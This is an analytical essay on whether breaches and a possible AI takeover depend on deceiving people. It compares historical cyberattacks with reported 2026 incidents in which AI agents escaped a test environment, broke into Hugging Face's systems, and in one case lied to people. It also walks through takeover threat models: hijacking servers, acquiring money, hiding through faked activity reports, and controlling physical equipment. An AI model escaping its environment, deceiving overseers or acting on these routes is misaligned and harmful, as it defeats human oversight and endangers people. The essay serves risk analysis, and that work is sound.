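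Many real organisations may be like this, though not all. Verizon found that in 2025 the median organisation had to patch 16 different flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting somewhere, up from 11 the year before. Fixing one completely took a median of 43 days, and in a separate set of scan records, 35% of such flaws were still open after four weeks. An outsider could not have reached all of them, since many would have been on machines behind a firewall. Even so, many of the companies breached through phishing in 2025 probably also had a flaw that would have let the attacker in.

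Many victims of exploits could presumably have been phished instead. If a company sees one phishing email sent to all 100 of its employees, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of clicking, there is a 76% chance that at least one will click.

The shares therefore reflect what attackers find easy and are used to doing as much as they reflect anyone's defences. A criminal who writes well but can't develop exploits might run an email campaign, while one who doesn't speak the victim's language might buy an exploit. An AI system could find different methods easy. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Orlando, 44% of the help they sought from AI with initial access concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting vulnerabilities. People made these choices too, mostly using models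 weaker than those that later broke into real companies. TechTarget points out that Verizon's breach data also predates Claude Mythos, and expects that later editions could show more exploitation.

To measure which routes are open to attackers, testers would have to try to enter the same organisations twice, once with deception forbidden and once with exploits forbidden. The share they entered in the first round would show how often an attacker could succeed without deceiving anyone, which counts of past breaches cannot show.

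## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the nine attacks compared below, only the one on the Axios library is known to have begun with someone being deceived. In the others, the attackers exploited software or logged in with a credential, though nobody has established how NotPetya's makers got the credential they used.

| Attack | Means of entry | Class | Target | Speed | What the attacker gained | What stopped it |
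|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | Flaw in database servers | Carelessness | Arbitrary | 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | Nothing | It ran out of machines, and operators blocked its traffic |
| WannaCry (2017) | Flaw in Windows file sharing | Carelessness | Arbitrary | Over 200,000 computers in about a day | Locked files, little ransom | A researcher registered a web address |
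| NotPetya (2017) | Altered software update | Routine action; unknown at the vendor | Mainly organisations doing business in Ukraine | About three hours, after ten weeks of preparation | Destruction of data | The attackers ended delivery themselves |
| FORCEDENTRY (2021) | Malformed image in a message | No person acts | Chosen person | The time a phone takes to decode an image | Control of a phone | Apple's patch |
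| Volt Typhoon (advisory of 2024) | Flaws in edge devices, then stolen passwords | Often carelessness | Chosen sectors | Stayed for five years or more in some networks | Lasting access to utilities | Investigators found it and warned victims |
| Oracle thefts (2025) | Flaw in exposed business software | Probably no person acts | Whoever ran the software | Seven weeks from first break-ins to extortion emails | Copies of documents | Emergency patches |
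| Axios library (2026) | False meeting with the maintainer | Deception | Chosen maintainer, arbitrary users | Three hours, after two weeks of preparation | Code running on developers' machines | A project member alerted npm |
| Hugging Face (2026) | Flaws in dataset processing, exposed credentials | No person acts, with some carelessness | Chosen by the agents | Under 13 hours from one server to administrator-level access | Internal credentials, private code | Monitoring flagged it within days |
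| WorkOS (2026) | Exposed application with a guessable login | Carelessness | Unclear | Five days before anyone noticed | Customer details and correspondence | An employee noticed heavy use |

### Reachable software and slow defenders

Every attack needed software that an outsider could reach, such as a server, a messaging app or an update system. That software had to accept what the attacker sent, either because it had a flaw or because the attacker held a valid credential. This was true even of the Axios attack, in which the attackers deceived the maintainer to get credentials that the npm registry would accept.

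The attackers also had to finish before anyone stopped them. Slammer needed minutes, while Volt Typhoon was able to take years because most of its victims were not looking for it.

Hugging Face was watching for intrusions but still caught this one too late. The company's account, quoted by skybrian, describes about two and a half days of "thousands of small, automated decisions" inside its systems. Including the activity before and after, the 17,600 recovered actions average nearly three a minute over four and a half days. Detection within days is quick compared with the other cases, but the agents needed only hours.

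The early detection may still have limited the damage. Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with its software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the agents had altered software that Hugging Face distributes, they might have reached its users the way NotPetya reached M.E.Doc's customers.

### Reaching many machines or a chosen one

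A scanning worm can reach a large part of the internet but can't be aimed at chosen victims, while a zero-click exploit can reach a particular person but costs much more. It costs more partly because a phone has several layers of protection. SecurityWeek reports that Google observed attacks on mobile devices often chaining three or more flaws to achieve one goal. Google counted 15 mobile zero-days in 2025, enough for only five complete attacks if each had used three.

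Attacks on exposed servers fall between the two. The attacker chooses a product, and the victims are whichever organisations run it, as in the Oracle thefts. Volt Typhoon chose its victims more carefully, but it still needed a flaw in a device they owned. An attacker set on one organisation may have to wait for a suitable flaw.

The supply of such flaws has been fairly steady. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts leave out any that went undetected. The Record notes that state-sponsored groups concentrated on edge devices such as routers and firewalls, and spyware companies on phones and browsers. Each kind of attacker seems to buy or build exploits that suit its targets.

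The agents at Hugging Face do not fit this scheme well. They chose a company first and then tried one route after another until something worked. A skilled human team can do the same, but its time is expensive, and while it works on one company it cannot work on another. An AI developer can run many agents at once. If running them becomes cheap, attackers will have less need to choose between reaching many targets and reaching a particular one.

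### Could someone have been deceived earlier?

A defender of the universal claim can accept everything in the table and still object that it starts too late. Perhaps somebody had to deceive a person months earlier to get the exploit or password used in the technical attack. This objection has some force, because the NotPetya update that reached M.E.Doc's customers depended on credentials stolen from someone else.

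The objection succeeds only if somebody deceived or manipulated a person at the earlier stage and the attack would have been impossible without that deception or manipulation.

WannaCry's makers took the EternalBlue exploit from the Shadow Brokers' leak of National Security Agency (NSA) tools. How the Shadow Brokers got it is unknown. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, thought the first tools came from an outside server where NSA hackers had stored them for operations. The later releases looked so different that he was almost sure they had several sources. He considered two possible sources for some of the material, a spy inside the agency and Hal Martin, a contractor arrested for hoarding secrets at home. Martin might have handed over the files or been hacked.

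Other accounts divide the same way. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia emerges as prime suspect in apparent NSA hack*, Aitel, a former NSA scientist, suggested that an employee had moved the tools to a less protected computer, which somebody then hacked. Sheridan's *ShadowBrokers Obtained Stolen NSA Info Via Rogue Insider* (2016) reports that the intelligence firm Flashpoint had "medium confidence" that a rogue insider took the tools, but Flashpoint reached that view four months before the group released EternalBlue. emptywheel's *The Russian Metadata in the Shadow Brokers Dump* (2017) relays press reports, citing unnamed US officials, that Russian hackers found NSA tools through a contractor.

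An insider who leaks files knows what he is doing. Someone may have manipulated him into it, or deceived Martin with a phishing email, but none of these accounts contains evidence of either.

Attackers probably didn't need the leak to attack Windows this way, either. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that was using a variant of another leaked NSA tool by March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. To install the tool, the group exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. EternalRomance, which NotPetya later carried, exploited one of the same flaws. Symantec could not establish how the group got the NSA's methods, but thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an NSA attack, which would have involved no deception.

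The attackers could plausibly have obtained M.E.Doc's credentials by deception, given the accused Russian unit's record of phishing, but this is undocumented. In their indictment, US Department of Justice prosecutors describe the unit's lures in other attacks in detail, but say only that the officers "gained access" to the M.E.Doc software's code. If prosecutors had known of a phishing email in this attack, they would probably have described it, though they may have had reasons to leave it out. They also allege that the same officers scanned South Korean networks for vulnerabilities before the 2018 Winter Olympics, so the unit did not rely on phishing alone.

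M.E.Doc's servers also seem to have been easy to attack. The security analyst Jonathan Nichols found that the update servers ran an old file-transfer program with a known flaw that let outsiders read and write files. He said further investigation was needed to show whether the attackers had used it, according to htxt's *Company at centre of NotPetya/ExPetr attack was using outdated software* (2017). A Ukrainian official, Dmytro Shymkiv, said that nobody had updated the servers since 2013. The vendor replied that he was talking about a disk used to store updates, Fortune (2017) reported. CyberScoop's *‘Patient zero’ of global ransomware incident was warned and owned before outbreak* says M.E.Doc's makers had reportedly received several warnings about their security. This evidence of neglect makes it likely that the attackers could have got in without a lure, whether or not they used one.

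A spyware company like NSO needs engineers to find flaws and customers to pay for the result, and both groups know what the product is. Google identified who first used 42 of the zero-days exploited in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) attributes 15 of them to commercial spyware companies and 12 to states.

A government could lie to a spyware company about whom it plans to target. If the company would otherwise have refused the sale, the attack would depend on a false belief. None of the evidence on FORCEDENTRY or BLASTPASS suggests that this happened. Such a lie is also not necessary in general, because a state that develops its own exploits has no supplier to lie to.

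**Passwords in public leaks** are the one candidate for which deception is well documented, at least as a common practice. Cisco Talos describes a campaign in which people searching for a program saw adverts for a fake installer that stole their passwords, and notes that criminals often sell accounts stolen this way on underground forums. OffSeq's *We've got one word for it, and it's usually the wrong one* summarises another Cisco Talos investigation, in which fake "prove you are human" checks delivered a program that steals credentials.

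In 2022, an attacker breached Cisco by taking over an employee's personal Google account, which held passwords synced from the employee's browser, and then making a series of deceptive phone calls (Cisco Talos, 2022). Recording the attack only as "stolen credentials" would leave out the calls.

Still, passwords also leak without any deception. Deception remains a plausible explanation for how a particular credential leaked, such as one that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset, until someone traces its source. Those agents probably didn't need the credentials anyway.

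### Human work that involves no persuasion

In a loose sense, humans were the weak point in every attack in the table, because people contributed to each one. Someone wrote the flawed software, someone else may have left it unpatched, and in most cases a person wrote the exploit.

But the universal claim is about deceiving or manipulating a person, and nobody tricked the engineer who wrote an exploit for a salary or the administrator who postponed an update. If such contributions count, the claim becomes true of every attack on any machine that people built, and it is no longer about persuasion.

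The broader version also would not justify relying on measures against manipulation, since these would not have stopped NSO's engineers from studying Apple's image decoder.

### AI systems that find flaws themselves

Some of the earlier links exist only because attackers usually get their exploits from other people. WannaCry's makers needed a leak, and a government without skilled hackers needs a company like NSO. An AI system that finds a flaw and writes the exploit itself needs neither, so it doesn't matter whether the leak or the sale involved deceiving anyone.

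In one real intrusion, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a flaw that nobody had reported. In a note on Hugging Face's timeline, Simon Willison identifies the flawed product as JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, although the agents may not have used all of them to escape.

Criminals may also have started using AI to develop exploits. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker Google had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had developed. A human attacker was in charge and planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

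The largest numbers come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Mozilla's count is better evidence than a total from the model's maker, because Mozilla knows its own code and judged the flaws worth fixing.

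Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by an analyst at the security company VulnCheck, questions these figures. About five months into the project, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 2,736. Among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings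 (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is a little harsh, since fixing a flaw takes longer than withdrawing a report, and 2,096 reports were still open. But it is hard to explain why Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its ledger showed 202.

Schneier is more sceptical still. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right about the other models, Anthropic has oversold Mythos, but the ability to find flaws is also more widespread than the company's announcements imply.

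Even on the sceptics' reading, AI systems find many real flaws, but some are in code that no outsider can reach, and others help an attacker only indirectly. For example, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The attacker could use it to make a convincing fake bank site, but would still have to deceive a customer.

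The flaws also stay open for a long time. By Anthropic's count in May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites 97 patched out of 1,596 flaws of all severities. Some of the delay was normal, because developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

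Keeping an unpatched flaw secret protects the software's users only if nobody else finds it. Garrity found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had evidently found them first. An attacker with a similar model could also find flaws that are being kept secret.

In the long run, developers who scan their own code may leave attackers with fewer flaws to find, as Anthropic hopes. That would make technical entry harder for both AI systems and people, but it would do less to stop attackers who use stolen passwords. An AI system that found no flaw in a cloud provider's software might still need a credential to get into a company's accounts, and the easiest way to get one might be to deceive an employee.

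## From entry to takeover: whether people must be deceived later

Breaking into a computer gives an AI system only a small part of what it would need for a takeover. The agents at Hugging Face got far into the company's systems, but OpenAI could still switch them off. A system seeking decisive and lasting power would need computers that its opponents couldn't switch off, money, a way to survive once defenders noticed it, control over physical equipment, and a way to keep what it had gained. If it could get even one of these only by deceiving someone, the takeover would require persuasion, though not at the start.

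| What it needs | Technical route | Route through people | Evidence for the technical route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Run on hijacked servers | Get someone to rent or buy servers | AI agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers |
| Money | Steal digital currency, trade, sell work online | Fraud, extortion, backers | Weak: WannaCry earned very little |
| Persistence | Hide, spread copies, outrun the defenders | Convince staff that nothing is wrong | Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years |
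| Physical control | Take over industrial controllers, robots or weapons | Get operators, contractors or soldiers to act | Power cuts in Ukraine in 2015, after entry by phishing |
| Lasting power | Machines that can maintain and defend themselves | Allies, a deal with a government, rule by threat | None |

### Computers and money

An AI system can use extra computing power to run more copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* roughly estimates how many. It assumes that training a system with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age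 population.

These figures describe an imagined system of around 2036, and the computers would belong to its developer. An escaped system would have only the machines it could steal or rent. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four capabilities, including obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deploying itself on new systems, and acquiring money or computing power. Running a few commands on somebody else's server, as the agents at Hugging Face did, is much easier than moving a large model there. The model would need powerful hardware, and the hardware's owner might notice that something was using it.

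Renting avoids that problem. Karnofsky points out that customers rarely have to appear in person to rent server time, so an AI system could pose as one. Whether this deceives anyone depends on how the provider checks its customers. If an employee approves the account based on a forged passport, the system has deceived that employee. If the sign-up is automatic, the system has only got past a program, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it signed up for an email address.

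The same goes for money. Karnofsky suggests AI systems could earn it through financial trading or research. A customer who buys a computer program from an AI system may wrongly think a person wrote it, but the sale depends on that belief only if the customer would otherwise have refused. Many customers would presumably care more about whether the program worked. But a bank has to know who owns an account, so an AI system would probably need a false identity or a human partner to open one. Digital currency partly avoids this requirement.

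So an AI system may not need to deceive anyone to get modest amounts of computing power or money. Nobody has shown that it could get as much as in Karnofsky's example without deception.

### Hiding from defenders

A system that defenders can find and switch off has to stay hidden, at least for a while. Volt Typhoon stayed in its victims' networks because they believed those networks were secure. Someone could reasonably say that the group deceived them for years.

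But the victims already held that belief before the group arrived, and the group mostly avoided giving them reason to change it. If leaving a mistake uncorrected counts as deception, then every undetected burglar deceives the householder. Producing false evidence is different. Volt Typhoon deleted selected log entries, and by doing so the group would have misled anyone who later relied on those logs.

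Karnofsky describes a more thorough version, which he calls "fakery". AI systems find security holes in the company servers they run on, and exploit them to appear hard at work on the company's business while using the servers for their own plans. The scheme depends on people believing false reports, although the AI systems don't have to win any employee's trust in a conversation. This is deception even on a narrow definition, and it is probably the hardest kind for a takeover to do without. Monitoring that the AI systems can't alter might help against it, but teaching staff to recognise a suspicious phone call would not.

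An attacker can do without concealment if it is fast enough, as Slammer was. But a takeover would also have to survive the following weeks, when everybody knew about it. Karnofsky's answer is that governments might hesitate to attack a group of AI systems with its own property and enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This kind of deterrence works through true beliefs, since governments have to understand the harm they would suffer if they attacked. The AI systems would still need time to build up that power, and would probably spend most of that time in hiding.

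### Stuxnet and the people inside the plant

Some industrial equipment runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. A remote attacker can't reach it unless somebody carries something in.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Reporters have attributed it to the United States and Israel. *To kill a centrifuge*, by Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, distinguishes two main versions. Someone had to install the early version directly on a computer or pass on an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick. The later version could copy itself through trusted networks and between USB sticks. Langner thinks the attackers may have added this ability because they had lost their way of infecting authorised staff's computers.

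Accounts of who carried the program in have changed over the years:

- Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Langner's view that the attackers infected contractors with legitimate access to the plant, whose mobile devices and USB sticks then went in with them.
- Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence entered the plant posing as a mechanic from a front company. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either loaded the program himself or infected the computer of an engineer who worked there.
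- Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) relays a later investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, as having played "a crucial role". Cyber Daily adds that he apparently brought in an early version with a water pump.

More than one account may be true, because the attackers seem to have infected the plant several times. In each account a person carried the malware across the air gap, but what that person knew varies. Contractors carrying infected USB sticks were doing their normal work and didn't know about the infection. The engineer in the 2019 account knew he was working against the plant, and he or his handlers deceived whoever let him in. Cyber Daily reports that Van Sabben knew the operation would delay the nuclear programme but not what kind of software he was installing.

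So an attacker may need a person to carry malware across an air gap, but does not have to deceive that person. Air gaps still put an AI system at a disadvantage compared with the states behind Stuxnet, which could call on intelligence services that had spent years recruiting people. An AI system would have to infect a contractor's equipment and wait, or find its own recruit.

Stuxnet's makers also deceived the people running the plant. The early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators in the control room saw nothing unusual. Langner says people often wrongly attribute this trick to the later version. That version suspended the normal control program, so any screen that displayed the values in memory showed the last ordinary ones. The staff might still have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had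 taken off their ear protection.

It is less clear that the attackers needed the deception. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by about two years, and that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed it longer. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. Secrecy let the attackers keep going and made the engineers doubt their own competence, but on this estimate a sudden, obvious attack would have caused much the same delay. The attackers would still have had to keep the operators from intervening until it was over.

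Many plants let operators close a valve or cut the power by hand, whatever the software is doing. An attacker who only wants to break a machine has to finish before someone reaches the switch. One who wants to keep using the machine has a much harder problem, because people can return the next day and disconnect the controllers. To stay in control, the attacker must stop them by force or threats, keep them from finding out, or have people on its side. Manual controls therefore protect better against takeover than against sabotage, at least while enough staff still know how to use them.

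### What writers on takeover assume about helpers

Karnofsky summarizes the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom gives a future AI system in *Superintelligence*. They include hacking software around the world, manipulating human psychology, generating wealth, improving the system's own design, out-planning people and developing new weapons. Manipulation is one of several abilities, and Karnofsky does not say in the summary that the others depend on it.

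Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win even with roughly human abilities, if there were enough of them. Human allies come up throughout his scenarios. They could rent servers and buy property that would look to the authorities like any other private business. But he offers them as one option, and AI systems might instead take over a company's servers unnoticed, or already be operating the drones and other military equipment they needed. People matter most in his scenario where a cautious society runs only a few AI systems. In that scenario, a single system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and soon afterward starts recruiting people.

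How much an AI system needs people depends partly on how much of the economy people have already handed over. For example, a system that already runs factories has less reason to recruit factory workers.

A team at the research organisation RAND considers human help necessary, at least for causing human extinction. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing.

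The article doesn't explain why no machine could do the helpers' work, and it treats persuasion and concealment as one requirement, although a system might manage one without the other. Extinction is also a different goal from takeover. The RAND team had to ask how an attacker could reach isolated communities of survivors, whereas a system seeking power could leave them alone. But a system that kept people alive would have to go on controlling them.

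Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system already in control could simply order people to do things, such as building weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason". The bogus reason might be unnecessary, since people under threat may obey without believing any story. But this argument assumes that the system has already taken over, so it better explains how such a system could cause human extinction than how it came to power.

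Most of this writing groups people who are deceived into helping an AI with people who help without being deceived. Karnofsky's list of recruitment methods includes manipulation, deception, blackmail, and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. Someone who accepts such a promise and understands who is making it is a willing accomplice. Neither that person nor a victim of blackmail need have believed anything false.

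It is harder to say whether paid helpers have been deceived. An electrician who wires a warehouse full of computers for the normal fee has not been bribed. If he thinks the customer is an ordinary company and would have refused the job had he known the truth, the work depended on deceiving him. If he never asks and wouldn't care, no deception was needed. I suspect many useful jobs are like the second case, because tradespeople rarely investigate their customers' long-term plans.

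The defences differ too. Checking odd requests through a second channel makes staff harder to deceive, but it does little to stop a colleague who has taken money or who sincerely wants the AI system to win. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action helps against all three, unless the attacker has recruited both approvers.

### Two calculations with invented figures

Some steps can succeed against any of many targets, while others must succeed against a particular one. The probabilities below are all invented and only illustrate how much this difference matters.

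Suppose that an AI system needs a server to run on, that any of 50 would do, and that each has a 5% chance of being open to a purely technical attack. If the chances are independent, all 50 are closed with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one is open with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the system needs one particular server, the chance stays at 5%.

This result depends heavily on the servers being independent. If all 50 run the same software and the same company maintains them, they may all be open or all be closed, and the chance that at least one is open falls back to 5%. If they form ten independent groups of five identical servers, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

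An attacker with few targets can partly make up for this by waiting. If the one required server had an independent 5% chance of being open each month, the chance of it being open at least once in two years would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The attacker would have to remain at large for those two years, though.

For the second calculation, suppose that the five needs in the table are steps on one path, and that each has an 80% chance of succeeding without deception. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed without deception is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It would be 59% at 90% per step, and 3% at 50%. A path can therefore be unlikely to work without deception even when each of its steps probably would.

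Correlation between the steps can change this result in either direction:

| Invented assumption | Chance that all five steps succeed without deception |
|---|---|
| 80% each, and all five succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Defences are weak (95% per step) or strong (65% per step) with equal probability | 44% |
| 80% each, independent | 33% |
| Each success alerts defenders, so the chances fall from 80% to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% | 7% |
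| 80% each, but two steps never fail together | 0% |

The second row is plausible because the same skill at finding flaws would help with several steps, as would widespread carelessness. The fourth row is plausible because a theft of money or computing power may start an investigation.

If four of the steps each have 50 independent targets and the fifth has only one, combining the two calculations gives a chance of 0.92⁴ × 0.05, or a little under 4%, for the whole path. Almost all the difficulty comes from the single required target, which might be a particular developer's shutdown controls or an isolated weapons network. An attacker with several possible paths could do better, but only if the paths didn't all require that same target.

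Writers on AI risk already use arguments with several steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case for concern as six premises. Such arguments can mislead, because dividing a path into more steps makes it look less likely unless the author remembers that someone who has completed four steps is probably good at the fifth.

This arithmetic cannot refute the universal claim, because the inputs are made up. It does show that the claim's defenders have to hold that the chance of a path without deception is zero. A 4% chance would be far from reassuring if the outcome were a takeover.

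### Whether an AI system would avoid deception

An AI system that didn't need deception might still use it, just as human attackers choose among the routes open to them. The better deception works, the more reason the system would have to use it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, June 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

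Forty-three of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters' own. This limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive the conversations were.

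In the last experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. People were willing to act on what the AI told them, though the sums were small.

However, the study gives some reason to think that an AI system could persuade people without deceiving them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. If that holds elsewhere, a system with enough true things to say would gain little by adding false ones. Adding them would also carry little risk, because participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were wrong.

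But recruiting someone for a takeover is very different from discussing a policy. Most people would presumably refuse if they knew the purpose, so the system would have to lie about it even if everything else it told them was true. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI could talk anyone into handing over a password or betraying an employer. Their participants had also signed up for paid conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A busy administrator may not reply to the first message, and the researchers note that login and identity checks may keep an AI system from reaching its targets.

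The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This matters little to an attacker who needs one click or one password reset, but a system that relies on loyal supporters would have to keep talking to them or give them some other reason to stay.

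In the 2026 incidents, an agent running Mythos 5 lied to people without needing to, while the agents at Hugging Face apparently deceived nobody. None of these agents was trying to take over anything, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether a system with that aim would choose to deceive people.

A person who is lied to may tell someone, as Ahmed Mansoor did, and exploiting software does not carry that risk. A system that can choose among 50 interchangeable servers has little reason to take it. But if the system needs one particular target and has no technical way in, its only alternative to deception may be to wait, so deception is most likely at the hardest steps of a takeover.
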